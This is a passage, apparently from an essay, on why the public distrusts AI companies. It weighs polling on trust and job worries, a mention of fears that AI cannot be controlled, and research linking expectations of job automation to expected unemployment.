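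The timing supports this explanation too. Distrust was already widespread in 2024, before most of the announcements in dispute. Among adults under 30, trust in businesses' use of AI fell by 10 points between 2025 and 2026, while the share who expected AI to reduce jobs rose from 62% to 75%. The two changes may have a common cause, but Gallup's figures can't show that one caused the other.

Concerns about jobs and data probably explain more of the distrust than missing names and dates do, but they don't explain all of it. In a 2025 interview with Wiblin, Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, discussed the public's fears, including the fear that nobody can control AI, which many safety notices are about.

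The causes are also hard to separate, because a convincing announcement can make people worry about work. Sacher and colleagues found that people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, both among the public and among Anthropic's staff. If a company proves that its unreleased model can do an accountant's job, accountants may believe the company and like it less as a result.
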